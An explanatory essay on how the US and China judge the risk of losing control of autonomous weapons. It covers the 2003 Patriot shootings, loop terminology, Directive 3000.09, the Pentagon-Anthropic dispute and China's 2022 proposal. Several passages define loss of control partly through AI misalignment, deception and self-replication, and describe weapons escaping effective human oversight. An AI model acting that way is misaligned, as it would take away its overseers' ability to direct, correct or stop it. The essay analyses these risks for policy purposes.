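# How states judge the risk of losing control of autonomous weapons, and what it does to deployment and rivalry

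## What does losing control of an autonomous weapon mean?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A few such weapons have been in use for decades, mostly on ships and in air-defence batteries, where missiles arrive too fast for a crew to handle each one by hand. Better sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) have since made the same ability possible in small drones and boats, and the main military powers disagree about how dangerous this is. Much of the disagreement concerns loss of control, which means that the people responsible for a weapon can no longer predict, direct or stop what it does. Each government has to estimate how likely loss of control is, how much harm it would do, and whether falling behind a rival would be worse. Such an estimate is usually called threat perception, and it covers dangers from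 a government's own weapons as well as from its rivals.

The definition of an autonomous weapon follows Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this changes little because the text defines an operator as a person. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* complains that the term still has no settled meaning and that people routinely use it for weapons with quite different degrees of human control. A White House memorandum has since given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

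### Where the person stands

Arguments about control usually focus on a person's place in the "loop", the steps from finding a target to firing at it. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop can watch the weapon and stop it, and a person out of the loop has no role once the weapon is active.

The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, is an example of a weapon with a person in the loop. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. According to Just Security, operators of the earlier versions flew the aircraft themselves for most of the mission and gave up control only in the final dive, when onboard guidance could keep following the target they had chosen even if the radio link failed.

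Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on American warships. The U.S. Navy says it can search for, evaluate, track and engage incoming missiles by itself, then assess whether it has destroyed them. The crew is on the loop, since sailors choose when to allow automatic fire and can order the gun to stop. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive allowed supervised weapons like this to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to counter manually, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets.

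The standard example of a weapon with a person out of the loop is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. Its crew makes the last human decision at launch, and nobody approves the particular radar it attacks.

These positions depend on orders as much as on hardware. The US arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", since the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet its chief executive told an interviewer in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts that operator in the loop. New orders could alter the operator's role overnight without any change to the drone, and a foreign observer could not see the difference.

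How much the person must do is also disputed. The US Department of Defense calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no fixed point at which anyone must act. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that even Pentagon officials cite a nonexistent requirement for a person in the loop. Many advocates of a treaty instead want meaningful human control, which means that a person must understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon, not just give formal approval.

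### Five ways of losing control

Few authors who write about AI and loss of control first define control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say this requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough time and capacity to deal with obstacles. They add that control is relative, so one party can hold it while another has lost it, and losing it at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Losing control in this sense does not require a superintelligent machine. For autonomous weapons, loss of control can mean at least five different things, which people often confuse.

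Technical failure is the most obvious way to lose control of an autonomous weapon. A sensor breaks, or the software meets a situation its programmers did not foresee, and the weapon attacks something nobody meant it to attack. The 2012 directive covers such failures but, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported, lists malfunctions and coding errors together with human error, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks. Grouping them suits a rule against every kind of unintended attack. It is less useful for estimating risk, because testing can uncover a coding error but offers much less protection against an enemy who studies the finished weapon.

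Supervision can also be nominal, when the person at the console has the power to stop the weapon but lacks the time, information or training to use that power well. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who had worked with the US Army's air defences for 35 years, wrote in *Patriot Wars* that officials considered the requirement for "positive human control" met by little more than "a warm body" at the control station. Supervision can become nominal even when the hardware works properly, often because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

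An enemy can also take away control by hacking or jamming. A hacker may be able to direct the weapon, while jamming only cuts its communications link, and what the weapon does next depends on how its designers programmed it. The earlier Department of Defense directive required that unmanned semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, not select new ones if they lost contact. But an army that keeps losing drones to jamming has a reason to let them choose their own targets, so that they can operate without a radio link. Without that link, the army can't call them back.

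A weapon may also interact with an enemy's automated system and produce a result that neither side designed. Suppose that one navy's drones close in on any radar that tracks them, and that another navy's guns fire on anything that closes in. Each system works as its makers intended, but together they can start a battle in seconds. Brookings (2024), a Washington research institution, publishes a glossary by US experts that defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", in part, as one in which a design specification or a technical failure sets off a "technological chain reaction" that governments cannot halt quickly, or at all. Neither navy can rule this out by testing its own system, because the enemy keeps secret how the other one behaves.

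Finally, a commander or a political leadership can lose authority over forces that still control their weapons. The US experts in the Brookings glossary separate command, the authority to tell someone what to do, from control, the act of telling them. If an officer launches an autonomous weapon against orders, the officer still controls the weapon, but the officer's superiors have lost command of the officer. The other half of the crisis entry covers such "unauthorized" use, along with situations in which governments no longer know which of their own actions will escalate the fighting. Autonomy makes the problem worse in one respect, because it leaves fewer people between an order and its effect who could refuse a bad order or report an unauthorized one.

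### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The incidents show how technical failure combines with supervision that exists only in name.

Patriot, which the Army first fielded in 1984, fires interceptors at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it, so changing modes moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop. Hawley traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived system designed to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, far above the crowded and ambiguous airspace in which Patriot works. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi ballistic missiles flew too fast for operators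 to approve each step, and after Patriot's apparent success against them the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), those findings never reached operator training.

The first shooting happened on the night of 22 March 2003, when a Patriot battery hit a Royal Air Force Tornado flying back to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly by answering a coded radio challenge, had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the aircrew did not know. The battery could send the encrypted challenge but had not loaded the codes for the simpler one that all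 coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and its crew had a poor picture of the airspace.

Then the Tornado began to descend. Patriot's programmers had given the computer very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, because they had worked from the many types available worldwide and not from the threat that Iraq posed. The Tornado's flight path met the criteria. A symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery, and the radio challenge brought no reply. The crew had about one minute. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. They fired, and their rules of engagement allowed it. Had they waited,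 the board found, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft changed course. (The board also named "autonomous" operation of the battery as a factor, but meant by it only that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.)

US Central Command officials blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder, according to the Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British account is more convincing because a failed transponder does not by itself make an aircraft look like a missile. The misidentification also required overly broad criteria for classifying missiles and a crew whose training gave them little reason to doubt the screen.

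Commanders then added a second human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, this arrangement helped cause the next shooting, on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire, which the director either did not know or had forgotten. The interceptor flew towards the false track, where its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

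Central Command published a different version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In it, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, each report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is right, people in the loop approved a false target because they relied on one another's mistakes. If Hawley is right, the director thought that the decision to fire was still to come, but the order to make ready had already handed it to the machine. Hawley's account deserves considerable weight because he led the Army's study of the human side of the shootings and his team read the inquiry documents, but he published it 14 years after the event. The command's summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a faster missile. The public record does not settle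 which version is right, but in both, people took the machine's classification as fact.

Hawley described this as automation bias, which he defined as unwarranted over-reliance on automation, and he put little of the blame on the crews. The causes went back years, to designers who left operators whatever the computer could not handle and to an Army that put inexperienced people in key positions. The general who asked for the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at such work. When a system is nearly always right, its crew learns to stop checking and will miss the rare case in which the system is wrong. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with an undertrained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode.

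Two of 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, counted some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, so Patriot hit about one flight in 20,000. It also stopped eight of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably the ninth, and the panel judged the missile defence a substantial success. Officials who want to field such a weapon and critics who oppose it can therefore both cite accurate figures. The panel wanted more operator control because it judged that a largely automatic protocol suits a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

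More control made Patriot less useful, however. After the second shooting the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so in Hawley's view the ruling took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. Forces still mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. In December 2024, according to New Lines Magazine, a US Navy ship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement. Both aviators ejected safely.

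### What American and Chinese experts mean by the term

Since 2019, Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on military AI, in which experts talk unofficially and keep their governments informed. The two teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each would know what the other meant. Official policy may differ from both glossaries, although the Chinese team includes retired colonels and professors from the armed forces' National University of Defense Technology.

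The American experts at Brookings define loss of control as a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. They include cases that result from the system's misalignment (goals that diverge from what people intended) or from its capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication. In the Chinese entry, dated 28 December 2025 and published in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military lawyer Li Qiang says that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. Writers instead define control and treat whatever falls short of it as loss of control. Li proposes that a system is out of control when it fails to operate in accordance with the objectives that people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

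The two definitions differ mainly in that "or". For Li, a system that departs from its intended objective is already out of control, even if an operator could still shut it down. In the American definition, misalignment is only a possible cause, and control is lost when people can no longer direct or oversee the system. If Patriot's software counts as AI, the battery that destroyed the Tornado was out of control by Li's definition, because its computer had marked a friendly aircraft for attack. It is unclear whether the battery was out of control by the American definition, because the crew could have held fire.

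Li's word "effective" would also exclude an operator who is present but has no real control. The American entry has no such qualifier. The closest equivalent in the Brookings glossary is the entry on meaningful human control, which requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. The Chinese counterpart, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), describes meaningful human control as a scholars' concept with no official military standing, and interprets it as human confirmation at critical points, including target verification and the moment before a strike. Taken literally, the Chinese interpretation keeps a person in the loop at those points, while the American one could allow a weapon that selects its own targets, provided that well-informed people released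 it.

Two more elements of Li's entry have no American equivalent. One is loss of control over knowledge, when extremists use an AI model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case the model does what its user wants, but the state loses control over who has the knowledge. The other is an analogy from international law, which has two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions as well as paying for and equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the act in question. Li suggests that both tests could apply to AI systems. The choice of test would matter a great deal for an autonomous weapon, because nobody orders its individual attacks. A state that bought, armed and launched the weapon would have overall control of it but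 might lack effective control of any given shot.

Both definitions concern AI in general, and neither mentions a hacked weapon or a disobedient commander. The glossaries differ more on autonomous weapons. The Americans adopt the Pentagon's definition. The Chinese group follows a 2022 government working paper, which divides autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and gives the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics: it is lethal, needs no human intervention throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways humans cannot predict. The Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it falls outside the Chinese "unacceptable" class because it hunts only radars. An American and a Chinese official could therefore both condemn uncontrolled autonomous weapons while meaning very different machines.

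### Three fears

Even governments that share a definition of losing control may worry about different countries' weapons. A government may fear that its own weapon will kill friendly airmen, as happened in 2003, or start a fight that nobody ordered. That fear is a reason to delay deployment, test more and give a person a real chance to stop an attack.

A government may instead fear that a rival will lose control of its weapons. The government can do little about that risk by being careful with its own weapons, because the rival would have to take the precautions. It then has reason to talk to the rival, perhaps even to share testing methods, and to have a hotline ready in case a malfunction looks like an attack.

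A state may instead fear that its rival's weapon will work well. It is then under pressure to field its own weapons (issue them to forces for operational use) and to supervise them less, because supervision takes time that a faster enemy will not allow.

Easing one of these fears can worsen another. Helping a rival test its weapons makes them less likely to escape control but also more likely to work well. A second human check reassures officers who worry about what their own battery might do, but alarms those who worry about having too little time to stop an incoming missile. Two governments could therefore assign the same probability to loss of control and act in opposite ways, because one is thinking of its own weapons and the other of its rival's. A minister who declares that autonomous weapons are dangerous may hold any of these fears, so the declaration alone is not enough to predict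 whether the country will slow down or speed up.

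## How does the United States judge the risk, and what has it fielded?

American policy treats loss of control as a risk that testing, training and review can reduce to a tolerable level, not as a reason to give up autonomous weapons. The clearest evidence is in the glossary of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023 is the latest published version). The directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The department accepts some errors, such as hitting the wrong aircraft, because a weapon that never fires cannot stop a missile.

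### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Every weapon under the directive must go through realistic tests, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators need a display that makes clear what the weapon is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must train them in the weapon's abilities and limits. Once the weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must watch for changes in its software or surroundings that call for new tests.

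Several of these rules would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, whose training left out test results showing that the system misclassified tracks. The rules also require testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", though testers cannot test against an enemy's secret software.

Unless exempt, autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The first approval must come from three officials: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal opinion. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers then want demonstrated results, a finished legal review,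 and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct any unintended behaviour. An approved weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval.

*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written at the Washington research institute CSIS before the 2023 revision, called this process "incredibly rigorous". The revision made the process easier to follow but hardly stricter. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the policy document grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, a set of ethical principles and a working group to support the reviewers, but no major new limit on developing autonomous weapons.

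### What it exempts and leaves undefined

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review and do not need the three senior officials' signatures. Semi-autonomous weapons such as the Switchblade 600 are exempt because an operator selects the target. Supervised weapons such as Phalanx, which defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and do not target people, are also exempt. A new battery similar to Patriot would probably be exempt too, even though Patriot killed three friendly airmen in this role. It would still have to pass the ordinary tests and legal review.

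The 2023 text also exempts supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, even when the attack is not sudden or massed. As the Navy buys more uncrewed boats, such weapons will be able to operate in more places without senior approval. The last exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones. Human Rights Watch pointed out that it also does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

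The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase with no definition. Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver is expected to last. The Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces the provision.

The key standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This reasoning has some merit, since a sailor facing an incoming missile has seconds, while the operator of a loitering munition may have half an hour, and a rule written for one would not suit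 the other. But the flexibility also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has broken its own standard.

"Acceptable" risk has no numerical threshold either. The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, which determines whether the senior review applies, depends on another loose term, "specific target group". An operator may approve such a group, for example a particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to attack it. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation detected by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the group. If they may, they would be choosing their own targets without having needed a senior review.

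### The dispute with Anthropic

The Department of War (2026), a secondary title for the Department of Defense since September 2025, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. A critic writing in Inkstick objected that the strategy treated procedural safeguards as liabilities and measured success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. Hegseth's statement concerns military AI in general, and it did not repeal the directive. Still, an officer deciding whether to wait for another round of tests would have little doubt that Hegseth would forgive deploying too early more readily than waiting too long.

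Within weeks the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over the same trade-off. In July 2025 the Pentagon had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes what followed. Press reports said that American forces had used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the military was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company would try to restrict that use. The Pentagon then asked its AI suppliers to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes".

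Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to run them. He gave this refusal late on 26 February. Earlier that day the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but that Anthropic's limits could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk. Parnell must have been using the term "autonomous weapons" narrowly, because Phalanx has been one by the department's own definition for decades.

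On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, bar defence contractors from working with it, and phase out its products within six months. Anthropic went to court on 9 March. A district court granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, undid the injunction.

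Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon claimed to want Claude in a fully autonomous weapon at the time, and the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any model of this kind in one. They disagreed about who should judge whether the technology is reliable. If Amodei was right, an honest senior review would have rejected the model anyway, and Anthropic's restriction would have made no difference to the Pentagon. But "lawful" is a weaker test than "reliable". A weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians would be illegal, while one that made more mistakes than it should might not be. The directive is also a policy, not a statute, so a company that agreed to "all lawful purposes" would be relying on a safeguard that the Pentagon could rewrite.

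The Pentagon also had a reasonable worry, because a commander whose supplier can withdraw a tool in the middle of a war has lost some control. Amodei's judgement concerned large general-purpose models, so we can learn little from it about autonomous weapons as a whole. The narrow software that steers a naval gun, for example, has different weaknesses.

### The order to update the directive

The dispute with Anthropic soon affected general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it. It also requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or alter it substantially without government approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly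 violate the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this provision as largely a response to the dispute.

The 90 days ran out in early September, but no updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026. In late September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the 2023 review as the one that applied. A new version could exist unpublished. By law, the defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, so they may see it before the public does.

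It is also hard to tell whether an update would be more or less cautious. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) took the memorandum as a sign of a more cautious administration, and parts of it support this reading, such as the requirement that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But in the same memorandum the White House complained of "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also set a modest standard for controllability, defining it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. An operator who could correct a weapon only after its first mistaken attack might meet that standard.

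### What the forces have received

The public record shows far less autonomy in American weapons than the policy allows. The autonomous weapons the United States is known to have fielded are mainly supervised defensive ones, such as Phalanx and Patriot in its automatic mode. Just Security found no report that American forces had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but also no official statement that they had not. Some projects might produce one, including Whiplash, which aims to build armed autonomous jet skis. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked over several months whether any weapon had passed the senior review, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons.

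Replicator was the most prominent attempt to field large numbers of uncrewed weapons quickly. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced it in August 2023. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two years and to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. When the deadline passed in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. The first weapon the Pentagon publicly named for the programme was the Switchblade 600, whose operator chooses the target. The shortfall therefore shows that the Pentagon struggles to buy drones in bulk, but it is poor evidence of either caution or enthusiasm about machines that choose targets.

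The second phase, Replicator 2, turned to defending bases against small drones, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under US Special Operations Command, took over the original effort. In 2026, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, reporting directly to the department's leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026).

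On 30 September Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, the highest level of operational headquarters (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

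The timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command is short. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo of 30 November by Owen West and Max Strasiser, the two officials in charge of the project, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. West and Strasiser want the command to reach initial operation by 1 October 2027. Their first deadline, 4 December 2026, was for guidance to the forces and instructions to the services on careers in robotics. They are to consult Congress by 31 December about powers over purchasing and other matters that normally belong to the services, and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that if none comes, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

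They described the command's mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing or the senior review, but a one-page schedule might leave them out anyway, and the directive will apply to the new command as it does to the others. "Unmanned" is a much wider category than "autonomous", since people fly many military drones by remote control. The command's creation is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wants many more uncrewed weapons soon, but not of how many will choose their own targets.

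### Is national review enough?

American officials argue that existing law and a careful national review make new international prohibitions unnecessary. The law of war already applies to every weapon, whether a person or a machine selects the target. Wood and Hamilton note that the Pentagon has checked since 1974 whether each new weapon could be used lawfully, and Directive 3000.09 adds the senior review. The Congressional Research Service cites another US paper, from 2018, which argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians, so a ban might lead to more deaths. Officials have also said that the United States could be forced to build autonomous weapons if competitors build them first. Washington has therefore favoured voluntary measures, such as its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI.

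Evidence supports part of this case. Patriot's record in 2003 shows that a supervised weapon can stop missiles that people could not have handled one by one. Operators reportedly use the Altius drone with less autonomy than it has, which suggests that people can keep limiting autonomy after the technology no longer requires them to. The claim about civilians is weaker because it describes what automated targeting could do under good conditions, not what it has done in war. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a bad weapon.

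Critics reply that the review cannot keep up. According to Wood and Hamilton, the problem is worst for machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data. Such software works best when engineers keep retraining it on fresh battlefield data, but even a small change in the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Each new version therefore needs testing, which can take longer than building the next one. If reviewers first see the weapon when it is ready to deploy, they are already behind, and any defect they find may be present in every later version.

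This is a strong argument, and it creates a dilemma for the Pentagon. The directive requires appropriate new tests when a fielded weapon is changed. Waiting for those tests may leave forces fighting with outdated software, but rushing means fielding software that nobody has properly examined. Wood and Hamilton do not call for cutting the review, since many rules that look like red tape date from accidents, some of them fatal. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside the companies, so that review runs alongside development. That might save time, though the advisers would give input only where a company wanted it.

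Funding may matter as much as procedure, because the directive relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to set standards and judge whether the weapons it oversees meet them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A much smaller office would probably struggle to test more weapons that change more often. If Congress accepts the cut, the critics' case will be much stronger.

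Some legislators want to set limits in law rather than trust the department to set them. The dispute with Anthropic prompted several bills, and MeriTalk lists one by Senator Elissa Slotkin that would forbid lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation. The Senate Armed Services Committee took a milder approach in June 2026. Its draft of the annual defence bill would write the senior review into law and require weapons to have a means for people to intervene, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Like the department, it treats loss of control as a risk to manage, but it is less willing to let the department alone decide the safeguards.

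The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Congress is due to receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, but a list of approvals cannot show how often the weapons go wrong. The repository could show this to the people who train the crews, if they had access to it.

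## How does China judge the risk, and what has it fielded?

Chinese officials call more insistently than American ones for weapons to stay under human control, but they publish much less about how their own forces ensure this. China appears to have released nothing like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, with its named reviewers and two rounds of approval. As a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, it must check whether each new weapon is lawful, but Gerald Mako complained in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that Beijing reveals very little about these checks. Outsiders have to rely on diplomats' public statements, journal articles by officers and engineers, and procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

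### What China's diplomats would ban

Chinese officials have consistently called in public for human control of military AI. A defence ministry spokesman did so in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). In June Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament affairs, told a UN meeting that all relevant weapons should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). In the same speech Shen called military AI an irreversible trend. In October Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, listed human control first among four principles for military AI. Sun added that countries should not use AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation*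 (2026).

"Human control" could mean approving every shot or merely being able to switch a weapon off. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is the nearest thing to an official explanation of the term. Chinese diplomats submitted it to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In it, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* traces the five characteristics of the unacceptable class to a Chinese proposal of 2018. The table applies these characteristics to two real weapons and an imaginary one.

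| Characteristic | Phalanx naval gun | Original Harpy | Imaginary drone that hunts soldiers but has an off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a payload able to kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole task | No | Yes, unless the launch counts as part of the task | Arguable |
| No way to stop it once started | No | Probably yes | No, as long as the radio link works |
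| Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No | No | No |
| Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No | No |

The diplomats suggested banning only weapons with all five characteristics, and no known weapon appears to have them all. A state would lose very little by giving up such a weapon. The law of war already forbids attacks that don't distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and no sensible commander would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that kept changing in unexpected ways. The Lieber Institute essay calls the position comfortable and low-risk for Beijing, because it leaves out many of the autonomous weapons China is developing.

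China says acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control, meaning that people can suspend them at any time and use them reliably and within the law. Phalanx would qualify. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would also qualify on paper, although Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, which makes their reliability debatable. Each country would choose its own safeguards for these weapons. The United States prefers national review to international rules, so it would have little reason to object.

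The original Harpy seems to fit neither class. It attacks only radars, which keeps it out of the unacceptable class, but its crew probably cannot call it back after launch, which would keep it out of the acceptable class too. The Chinese diplomats did not say how to treat weapons that fall between the two classes. The answer matters to China because it bought Harpies from Israel in the 1990s.

Jamming creates a similar difficulty. A drone with an off switch meets the Chinese test for an acceptable weapon, but nobody can stop it once an enemy cuts its radio link. For loss of control, whether anyone can stop a weapon in the conditions where armies will use it matters more than whether it is unstoppable by design. The 2022 proposal does not make clear which of the two makes a weapon unacceptable.

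Besides the narrow ban, the diplomats proposed that countries restrain their research, train the people who develop and use the weapons, and keep people involved throughout a weapon's life. They also wanted military AI to help prevent unintended escalation. These are sensible precautions against loss of control, but each government would judge its own compliance.

### How firmly China holds to the narrow definition

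China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supports negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", and calls for governments to agree first on what the weapons are and which of them a treaty would cover. A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) called for a balance between military security needs and humanitarian concerns. The working paper does not mention the five characteristics, but it does not withdraw them either.

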